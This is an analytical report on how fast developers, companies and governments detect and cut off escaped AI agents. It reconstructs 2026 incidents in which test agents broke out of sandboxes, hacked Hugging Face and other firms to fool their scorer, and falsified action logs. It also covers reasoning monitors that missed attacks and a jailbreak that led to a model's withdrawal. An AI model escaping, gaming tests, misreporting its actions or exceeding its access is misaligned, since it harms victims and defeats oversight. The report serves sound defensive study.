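# How fast governments and companies could cut off a detected rogue AI

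## Why does response speed matter to an AI that gathers power slowly?

A rogue AI is one that acts outside the control of its developer and its operator, in ways that neither intended. Researchers worry that a capable one might resist correction and, in the worst case, take power from people altogether. In some takeover scenarios, the AI gathers power over months or years by earning or stealing money and renting computers, until nobody can stop it. Such a plan is vulnerable because companies and governments can close accounts, freeze funds and switch off machines. How much protection this gives depends on how long they take and how much they miss.

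*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a narrower definition of loss of control, taken from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, under which people have lost control only if regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible. That definition suits a study of catastrophes, but it would exclude an agent that its developer shuts down within hours, and a study of response speed needs such cases.

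### What a rogue AI needs to keep running

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights, together with the software that runs it. It needs compute (chips, servers and electricity) to run. Large models use specialised chips (GPUs) that are expensive and sit mostly in data centres. Renting and paying for them both require an account in the name of a person or a company. Each of these needs gives outsiders some control over the AI. For instance, the hosting company can stop the server, and the bank can stop the payment.

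Gruetzemacher gives a longer list of "survival dependencies" for an AI that operates worldwide: data centres, networks, power supply, factories and autonomous robots. The AI needs all five at that scale, though just some of them could be enough for it to survive in one place or region. The list leaves out money, which probably matters more than robots to an AI at the start of a slow plan, because the AI has bills to pay and no factories yet.

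In one small case, a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found an AI agent unexpectedly trying to mine cryptocurrency (use computers to earn newly issued digital coins) without permission during training, according to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026). Because this happened during training, it is evidence that an agent may try to make money this way, but little evidence about whether one could keep the proceeds.

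An AI running on stolen compute would not have to pay for it. In May 2026 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published an experiment in which AI agents attacked a chain of deliberately vulnerable computers. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that the agents found weak web applications, stole credentials, transferred model files and started new servers that could continue the attack from the next machine. When the files belonged to Qwen, a family of models that anyone can download, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of tests and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33%, Euronews (2026) reported. Palisade also calculated a theoretical case in which Opus produced 13,000 copies within twelve hours.

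The researchers call that figure an upper limit. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* lists the reasons: the test machines had weak defences, the researchers told the agents which machines to attack, and a rogue agent outside the laboratory would have to find vulnerable computers with powerful enough GPUs by itself. The researchers expect these barriers to weaken as agents get better at hacking. But while suitable hardware remains hard to steal, a rogue AI running a large model would probably have to rent some of it, and would again need money and a name to do so.

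### Slow accumulation and fast strike

Slow accumulation is a takeover strategy in which an AI gathers money, compute and influence over months or years before any open conflict. It does not require an AI far cleverer than people. In the usual version, copies of the AI do paid work or trade in markets, and the earnings pay for servers that run more copies. Human helpers, some deceived about who they work for, hold property on the AI's behalf. One objection is that people could unplug the servers. Those who take the scenario seriously reply that some servers would by then be out of reach, because they legally belong to somebody else or nobody has noticed what runs on them. Who is right depends largely on how real institutions behave.

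A fast strike is a takeover strategy in which an AI acts decisively within hours or days and needs few resources beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that advanced AI would probably kill everyone, gave an extreme version in 2022, writing that losing to a far more capable AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead "within the same second". AI Impacts, a research group, quotes this line and argues that an AI that killed everybody at once in a society like today's would probably doom itself too. Power stations and chip factories need human workers, so the objection applies to any AI that still depends on them. It is much weaker against an AI that has already built its own machinery.

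If an AI's decisive act takes an hour, a bank that needs three days to freeze an account can't help once the act has begun. It could help only earlier, if somebody noticed traces of the preparations. An AI that gathers power slowly has to keep its accounts open and its servers running through every week of its plan, and one thorough response in any of those weeks could end it. An AI might also combine the two strategies by gathering resources quietly for a year and then striking.

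Gruetzemacher describes a short "self-exfiltration window" in which a capable AI has just become independent but still relies on compute and network connections that people can identify. If people respond after that, stopping the AI causes more disruption. The mildest responses in Gruetzemacher's scheme disrupt at most a single data centre, the next class cuts off whole cloud regions or parts of the network, and the most severe shuts down power and production, harming perhaps billions of people. Gruetzemacher expects the jump from one data centre to wider restrictions to be abrupt. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the policy institute RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) likewise warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger.

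### Five stages of a response

A response has five stages: detection, attribution, decision, execution and clean-up. An invented case illustrates them. On 1 March, an AI agent that has escaped its operator's control uses a stolen identity and payment card to open an account at a cloud company. It rents servers and runs copies of itself on them.

On 21 March, the cardholder complains and the bank alerts the cloud company. The detection lag, which is the time from the start of the harmful activity until someone able to respond notices it, is 20 days. The company's fraud team has noticed a stolen card but has no reason yet to suspect an AI.

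Attribution means working out who or what is behind the activity and which accounts, servers and funds belong to it. The fraud team needs until 24 March to connect the account with two others at the same company and to establish that no person is directing the software. In a larger crisis, this stage could delay every later step. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four RAND exercises in which officials and analysts played the US president's senior security advisers during a massive cyberattack. The players did not learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible until the second half, set a week later. Until then they faced incompatible options, because an attack by China would have called for military preparations against China, while a rogue AI would have called for rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The one-week delay was scripted,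 so it doesn't show how long attribution would take in practice. But the players were willing to isolate data centres that might be compromised whoever the attacker was, which suggests that this step need not wait for attribution.

Decision time runs from attribution until someone with authority orders action. In the invented case, a manager orders the suspension of all three accounts on 25 March, a day later. The order is easy to give because a stolen card is involved. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so officials might spend this stage arguing about whether they face an emergency. One remedy is to set rules in advance, like the "circuit-breakers" that halt US stock trading when prices fall steeply. Gruetzemacher cites these but recommends them mainly for accidents. Against an AI that actively resists, Gruetzemacher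 prefers deliberate steps that each need approval at a higher level than the last, which takes time.

Execution time runs from the order until the account, server or money is cut off. Here it is ten minutes.

The last stage is clean-up. Coverage is the share of the target's money or compute that an action reaches. The AI has a fourth account, at another company, that nobody has connected to the case. If the four accounts are the same size, suspending the other three gives 75% coverage. The surviving copies keep earning, and by 6 May the AI rents as many servers as it did before the suspension. This rebuilding is called regrowth. The second company finds and closes the last of the accounts on 20 May. Gruetzemacher argues more generally that lifting restrictions before removing the threat brings back the original problem, because surviving or dormant copies can start up again.

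How fast was the response? The dates allow at least five answers.

| Count starts | Count ends | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Order to suspend | Servers stop at the first company | 10 minutes |
| Attribution | Servers stop at the first company | 1 day |
| Detection | Servers stop at the first company | 4 days |
| Account opened | Servers stop at the first company | 24 days |
| Account opened | Last server stops anywhere | 80 days |

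The first company could truthfully announce that it acted within minutes, even though the AI ran for eleven weeks. The ten-minute figure fairly measures the speed of the company's switch, and the four-day figure that of its staff. The last two rows matter most for the AI's prospects, because it was gathering resources the whole time.

Institutions can partly make up for slow shutdowns by reaching more of the AI's compute. Suppose that compute doubles every *d* days when nobody interferes, and that institutions complete a round of shutdowns every *T* days, each removing a share *c* of what the AI holds. From one round to the next, its compute changes by a factor of (1 − *c*) × 2^(*T*/*d*), so it shrinks only if *T* is less than *d* × log₂(1/(1 − *c*)). In the invented case, the AI grew fourfold in 42 days, doubling every 21 days. Rounds that remove half of its compute would have to come more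 often than every 21 days to shrink it. The limit is 42 days at 75% coverage, about 70 at 90%, and about 140 at 99%. A slow but thorough response can therefore work better than a quick but patchy one. This calculation assumes steady growth and equal coverage in every round. The second assumption is optimistic, since an AI that lost three accounts would probably behave differently afterwards.

### Who can cut off what

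No single institution can carry out all five stages. Each has limited control over part of what the AI needs.

| Institution | Lever | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Stops running the model; withdraws users' access | No hold over copies of the weights elsewhere |
| Cloud or hosting company | Suspends accounts and stops servers | Reaches only its own machines |
| Bank | Blocks payments and freezes accounts | Reaches only money it holds or handles |
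| Stablecoin issuer | Freezes its coins at a given address | Has no power over other currencies |
| Cryptocurrency exchange | Stops withdrawals and conversion into ordinary money | Reaches only funds that customers keep there |
| Police and courts | Seize servers and funds; order companies to act | Need foreign help beyond their own borders |
| Sanctions office | Forbids dealings with a named party | Binds only those under its jurisdiction |
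| Cyber agency | Issues warnings and coordinates defenders | Often cannot switch off private machines itself |

A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency pegged to an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Many cryptocurrencies have no one in charge, but a company usually issues a stablecoin and can often freeze it. Sanctions are legal bans on dealing with particular people, organisations or countries. A sanctions designation is a government's listing of a named party under such a ban. Banks and other firms in that jurisdiction must then refuse the party's business.

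Governments mostly act through companies. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, and the company had to carry out the order, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The reason was national security and no AI had gone rogue, but the government could use the same kind of order against a rogue model. Players in the RAND exercises thought the government would struggle to shut down robots, vehicles and industrial systems without the firms that build and run them. Smith and colleagues report that the players thought the United States had neither the plan nor the capabilities to do so.

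### Why the evidence comes mostly from crime

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented an AI that sustained itself for long outside human control while authorities hunted it. AI agents broke out of tests during the year, including OpenAI models that hacked another company, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). But escaping a test is much easier than surviving for months while being hunted. Estimates of how long a detected AI could last therefore have to rely on evidence from other targets that institutions have tried to cut off.

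Criminal networks are the closest comparison to a rogue AI. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices that one operator or group controls remotely, so it resembles an AI running on compute it does not pay for. Ransomware gangs use malicious software to lock a victim's files, or threaten to publish them, until the victim pays. They have to collect, move and spend money while police pursue them, as would a rogue AI living on its earnings. Other comparisons are fraudulent cloud customers, for rented compute, and parties under sanctions, for money.

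A more direct reason to look at crime is that the first people to notice a rogue AI would probably mistake it for a criminal, as the fraud team did in the invented case, and handle it with the same staff and procedures. The mistake would be reasonable, because a rogue AI and a criminal's AI agent could look much alike to a hosting company. Experts who spoke to Live Science about the Palisade experiment worried less about AI acting out of control by itself than about criminals using agents to automate familiar hacking techniques.

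Detection lags taken from known criminal cases are likely to be too short, because they exclude operations that nobody ever found. This bias is hard to correct, since those operations leave no dates to measure.

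## What happened when AI agents broke out in 2026?

In 2026, agents from several AI developers got out of tests and into the computers of real companies. In one of these breakouts, in July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies have published detailed timelines of the attack. Nobody intended it, so the agents meet the definition of a rogue AI, although they ran on OpenAI's own servers throughout.

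The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an AI has to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that it ran the models without its products' safeguards to measure their full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but could download software packages from an internal server. The two models were GPT-5.6 Sol and, more importantly, a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not plan to release. Some tasks were probably impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the 898, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

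### Six weeks of early signals

On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. On 26 May, agents used a flaw in the server to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at about the same time, but OpenAI does not describe any action that followed.

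On 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator rights over the server. The next day, a monitoring tool alerted staff that something was scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other machines. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The failure here was the decision not to stop it, since detection had taken about a day and the attribution was broadly correct.

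Over the following week, the agents sent the server so much traffic that it stopped working late on 4 July. After an alert on 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of it. They took it offline the same day and revoked the agents' credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on OpenAI's talk at a security conference, lists these steps under 4 July, the day of the outage. A rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July (all times are UTC). OpenAI admits that the incident response leaders did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered, even though responders had come across it on 27 June.

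Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again, 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. OpenAI had restarted the agents itself, so although their return resembles regrowth, no surviving copy had to rebuild anything. The research model had also trained during the weeks when the message board and internet access existed, and cleaning the server could not undo what the model had learned from using them.

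### The break-in and Hugging Face's response

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in this round. About 1,200 of them found a new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These counts come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

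On 9 July, the agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing platform, and used it as an outside base. At 04:38 on 11 July, they extracted confidential data from a Hugging Face machine, and at 16:07 they ran their first command on one. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one machine to having administrator rights over several groups of servers. They copied private data and source code until 13 July.

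The agents' last action came at 14:14 that day, after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The attack inside Hugging Face therefore lasted about two and a half days. Some accounts give four and a half days because they count from the agents' first steps outside OpenAI on 9 July. The two companies also differ on when the agents gained full control of the Modal customer's application. noze gives 04:01 on 9 July, from Hugging Face's records, while OpenAI first confirms it at 11:34.

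Hugging Face has not published exactly when it noticed the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated Thursday 16 July, places the detection "earlier this week" and the attackers' spread through its systems over a weekend. This suggests that the company noticed on Monday 13 July, about two days after the break-in. According to noze, several of the company's security tools issued alerts during the attack, but nobody raised their priority or connected them in time. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

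By 16 July, the company had closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines, revoked the credentials it knew had been stolen and reported the attack to law enforcement. It still did not know which AI model had attacked it, or on whose behalf. Players in the RAND exercises were willing to isolate machines before they knew who the attacker was, and this was therefore realistic, at least for a company protecting its own systems.

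However, Hugging Face may not deserve all the credit for ending the attack. METR found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, more than a day before the last recorded action, and could not establish why. Fewer agents were still attacking by the time the defenders cut access.

### How OpenAI found its own agents

On 17 July (16 July according to Willison), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

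OpenAI's response began at 12:03 on 19 July, when an alert showed agents attacking its internal systems. This alert led the company to discover the earlier break-in at Hugging Face. Some of the agents attacking the internal systems were running on a different unreleased model. These newer agents had found key material and code that earlier ones had left in the package server's storage, and used them to regain administrator rights. OpenAI states that these internal attacks did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in.

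Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. Meanwhile, the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a protected store, took full control of a server and created a new administrator account. Responders deleted that account at 00:55 the next morning.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package server while investigating, so the two companies were probably looking at the same incident. OpenAI told the public about the incident on 21 July.

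OpenAI then extended the shutdown from the test to the models. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all workloads of the research model's family and locked away the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference (running a model) for the research model and others derived from it. OpenAI does not explain what was left to stop that day if every workload had already ended. On 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint (a version of a model saved during training), which had been running with little traffic.

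### The five stages in figures

| Stage | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | About 2 days (11 July to, probably, 13 July) | 8.3 days (11 to 19 July) |
| Attribution | About 7 days (13 to 20 July) | About 1 day (19 to 20 July) |
| Decision | Probably under a day including execution; did not wait for attribution | No separate time published; under 5.6 hours from the alert for the test runs |
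| Execution | Included above | Test runs: at most 30 hours. Model family: 3 to 5 days, including the decision |
| Clean-up | Up to 3 days for the main repairs (13 to 16 July) | 6 days to find the last checkpoint (23 to 29 July) |

OpenAI's detection lag was eleven and a half days counted from the renewed internet access on 8 July, or 54 days counted from the first internet access on 26 May. OpenAI considers some of the May activity unrelated to the later attack, so 54 days is a fair figure for the general problem of agents escaping but not for this break-in. The count could also end a day later, because the alert on 19 July concerned other activity and OpenAI first saw evidence of its role in the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. Press accounts mostly give a week. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) counts a week from the event itself,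 and The Decoder counts "at least a week" from the first problematic behaviour.

Eighteen days passed between the break-in and the last known shutdown. OpenAI is the only source for most of the dates after 13 July. METR did not examine OpenAI's response or the later attack on the company's internal systems, and did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

### Why noticing took longer than stopping

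One reason is that the agents were supposed to be hacking. A scan of the internal network would alarm most companies, but the responders on 27 June could link it to a test of hacking ability, which probably made it look harmless. Responders could explain away a scan in a similar way at any organisation whose AI agents have broad permission to explore and attack systems, such as a security firm.

Another is that OpenAI's monitoring largely left out research tests. The company had for some time used automated monitors to read its models' chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before acting, but mainly for agents that write code for its staff. Forlini reports that the monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation. OpenAI also found that this kind of behaviour was not clearly either a safety problem or a security problem, which separate teams handled.

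OpenAI has since extended its monitoring and told its teams to pause any activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimates that the new system would have called in the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning, but OpenAI made it after studying this case. The security team also might not have stopped the run. The staff on call in June had an alert and a correct explanation, but they let the run continue.

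Hugging Face struggled with the volume of the agents' activity. Its investigators recovered about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which had failed. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's engineers, who wrote that defenders had to connect thousands of faint signals across several systems while the agent kept trying new paths. The engineers thought a human attacker could have found the same weaknesses but would have tried far fewer routes.

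Attribution was slow because neither company had enough evidence on its own. Hugging Face could study the attackers' commands but not the model or the people behind it. OpenAI had complete records of its agents' actions but did not know there was anything to look for. OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, but it took three more days and a lucky overlap of credentials to connect the attack to OpenAI's agents. An operator who wanted to stay hidden would not have phoned Hugging Face to say who was behind the attackers.

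Stopping the test was comparatively simple because OpenAI owned it and didn't need the agreement of any court, foreign police force or other company. Even so, nobody could stop all of it at once. OpenAI is now building tools to find and halt test runs company-wide by type of task or agent, which implies that its responders had no reliable way to do this in July.

### Refused help and stolen credentials

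Hugging Face also used AI for defence. Language models sorted its security alerts and helped to reveal the attack. The company then tried to analyse the attackers' log, first with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

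*Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) described this on 20 July as a battle against the cyberattack. Hugging Face itself mentions the refusals only in connection with the log analysis, so they may have slowed the investigation without delaying when it cut the agents off. The models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

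Nobody has published how long a delay the refusals caused. Hugging Face estimates that AI let it do in hours an analysis that would usually take days, so a defender without a substitute model might lose days. It advises defenders to prepare for an attack by choosing and testing a model they can run on their own machines. The company adds that this is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models, which seems right, because the same safeguards also hinder attackers. OpenAI had deliberately left its own safeguards out of this test. A better remedy would be to give verified defenders a quick way to get an exemption, though attackers would certainly try to get one too.

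According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the credentials that the agents had taken, because the agents had encoded their data. The investigators found the rest after working out the encoding. If Hugging Face had cancelled only the credentials from the simple search, the agents could have got back in with any of the other three quarters that still worked.

### Another company's computers

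The base at Modal was the closest these agents came to having their own compute. One of Modal's customers had left an application open to the public without a password, and the agents exploited it to run their own commands there. Modal's platform itself was not breached. The agents also used credentials that had already leaked to store files in a customer's account at another company, which OpenAI does not name. Forlini reports that OpenAI eventually counted four such accounts at four outside services.

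The borrowed environment was useful mainly as a relay. The models are far too large to run there, so every decision still came from OpenAI's servers. Closing the application would have deprived the agents of a convenient base and perhaps delayed them by some hours, but it would not have stopped them.

The agents were working from an application that belonged to a Modal customer and ran on Modal's machines, which complicated the response. Hugging Face could block traffic from the application but did not control it. While fighting the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved the agents' logs from the application and used them to reconstruct the attack. Modal's part became public only on 28 July, fifteen days after the attack ended. If an AI deliberately spread across many such systems, each owner would see only a small, ordinary-looking problem, and few would have a reason to tell the others about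 it.

### Breakouts at other developers

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The search began on 23 July, and Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that by 24 July the company had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. Its Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration by Anthropic and an outside partner had left the connection open. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations.

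The earliest of these three incidents dates from April, so Anthropic took roughly three to four months to notice it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* adds a fourth, which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 caused in January and Anthropic found in August. The first search missed it because a set of records was left out. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else of similar severity.

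| Case | Start | Developer noticed | Detection lag | Told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 8 days | 21 July |
| Anthropic, earliest of the first three incidents | April | 24 July | 3 to 4 months | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | 6 to 8 months | September |

Anthropic's lags are much longer mostly because nobody was looking. No alarm went off, and neither of the two victims that the company had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work and ended with the test. All the runs were over by the time Anthropic learned of the attacks, so the speed of its response made no difference to the damage. The company was quicker to disclose the attacks. It notified its partner and began contacting the victims three days after finding the first three incidents, and published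 an account three days after that.

In one part of these cases, the response was much faster. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. PyPI's automatic security systems removed it after about an hour, without identifying who or what had uploaded it. By then, fifteen computers had installed and run the package. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to enter that company's systems, where removing the package no longer helped.

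The same run was a small test of the idea that an AI needs money and a name. Claude needed an email address to open an account at PyPI, and the email provider it tried required a phone number. Claude looked for ways to pay for a number, including cryptocurrency and other people's payment credentials, but failed. The identity check blocked Claude at that provider but had little effect overall, because Claude then found a free email service that didn't ask for a phone number.

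Anthropic at first blamed these incidents mainly on the faulty set-up. After further study, it concluded that the models had also tended to explain away evidence that their surroundings were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which read the reasoning of Claude Mythos 5, would have missed the PyPI attack because it accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. A separate system that blocks actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. OpenAI's plan to monitor its agents' reasoning may run into the same problem.

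Isolation would not have prevented every case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a further incident, which the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and the Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Four large developers had breakouts within one year, so carelessness at a single company is unlikely to explain them.

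### Agents in pursuit of a passing mark

None of these agents is known to have been trying to survive. OpenAI describes its agents as looking for the answers to their test. METR's more precise account, based on about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning, is that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Anthropic likewise found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide.

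OpenAI's agents researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated. But the agents aimed these at the scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to mislead human reviewers. It took eight days to notice the agents, even though they made no serious effort to avoid staff's attention and their traffic had already crashed a server. An AI that needed months of secrecy would presumably try harder to avoid notice, so detecting it would probably take longer. On the other hand, the tests lacked protections that OpenAI uses in its products, and the company found that its product's automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Developers are also watching their tests far more closely than they were in June.

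The execution times are harder to apply to other cases. OpenAI could stop its agents because it owned the servers, held the weights and needed nobody's permission. If a rogue AI were running on rented or stolen machines elsewhere, its developer would be in much the same position as Hugging Face was in July. Hugging Face locked the agents out of its own systems within about two and a half days of the break-in, but it could not stop the agents themselves, and OpenAI's tests went on for another six days.

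## How quickly can a model be switched off at its developer?

A developer can stop a model most easily when every copy runs on servers that the developer or its business partners control. The clearest timed case came on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all customers after an order from the US government. Officials feared that people would misuse the models, though neither had gone rogue.

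Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are versions of one model, which Anthropic released on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations. Fable 5 was open to the public, with safeguards that block dangerous requests. The trouble began with a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past such safeguards.

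### The days before the demand

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found the jailbreak in the week of Fable's release and told Anthropic about it. The government heard of it partly by accident. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on Thursday 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke the same day.

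Counting from that Thursday, the government took about a day to issue a formal order. But the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. If so, one day understates the decision time. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties wrote to the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, to ask when any part of the government had first raised the concern with the developer (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

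### Friday 12 June, hour by hour

Most of the times below come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. The exact time of the order comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. All are in US Eastern Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Early Friday | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable, according to one official |
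| 1:00 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take down both models, according to a source at the company |
| 2:30 p.m. | The reported deadline passes with both models still online |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written order |
| 8:50 p.m. (probably) | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended access |
| About 10:00 p.m. | Users have lost access |

Anthropic therefore took under five hours to carry out the order. The cut-off came about nine hours after the reported 1 p.m. demand, and nearly half of that time passed before the order was issued. The total would be longer if officials had already asked Anthropic to withdraw the model that morning, but the source at the company says the 1 p.m. call was the first warning.

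The switch itself probably took less time than these figures suggest. The 8:50 p.m. entry comes from IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), a copy of Anthropic's notice whose time stamp appears to be in UTC. If it is, Anthropic announced the suspension three and a half hours after the order. The company spent some of that time working out what the order meant. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, phoned Lutnick after realising that the letter would force the company to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

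Anthropic also had to involve the cloud platforms that sell access to its models. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which Amazon's cloud business says Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions.

The order barred only foreign nationals, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. An institution in a hurry may often have to choose between cutting off everyone and taking the time to identify the users it must cut off. In June, cutting off everyone meant recalling a product that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

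### Why it took hours and not weeks

The government knew which company to call, so it didn't have to trace who was running the models. Anthropic could reach every server through which customers used them. The order warned of criminal and civil penalties, and the company complied while disagreeing with it. The written order seems to have mattered a good deal, because Anthropic had let the informal deadline pass.

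Lutnick could act quickly because he used an "is informed" letter, a private notice from the Commerce Department telling one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly.

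The order's legal basis was disputed. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model as a controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also advised that using software over the cloud is not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order. None of this delayed the cut-off, because Anthropic complied first and argued afterwards. A developer that waited for a court ruling would probably have kept its models online for much longer than five hours.

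### Was the order justified?

The government argued that Fable's safeguards had failed on a model with dangerous hacking skills, and that Anthropic would not take the problem seriously. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports that concerns about suspected Chinese access were a further motive, but it was unclear how the White House had learned of that access. According to Nolan, Anthropic said officials had never raised the suspected access with the company.

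Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and revealed no abilities that other models lacked. Amazon's report included one working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic later found that every model it tested could produce the same one, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion.

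Anthropic's argument about this jailbreak is better documented, though much of the evidence comes from its own tests. A US official told Axios that the government had also run tests, but the official didn't give the results. Similar disputes could delay a response to a rogue AI, because its developers may also see the early signs as minor, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

### How a rogue AI would differ

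Fable and Mythos did nothing to prevent the shutdown, and no copies were known to be running outside the control of Anthropic and its partners. These conditions were close to the best a government could hope for. The case does not show how long a shutdown would take if the AI had hidden copies or interfered with the tools that staff use to stop it.

Withdrawing a product is also easier than stopping a model. The order did not bar Anthropic's American employees from using both models. To stop a rogue AI, a developer would have to shut down every copy inside the company too, including those in tests and training runs that few people know about. OpenAI took about nine days to do this after discovering its part in the July breach.

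A developer cannot switch off copies of its model on other people's machines. Hugging Face, for example, ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyse the July attack, and the model's Chinese developer could not have turned it off there. The June figures would apply to a rogue AI only until somebody, or the AI itself, copied its weights elsewhere.

### The return of the models

Anthropic's engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day, 19 days after the cut-off.

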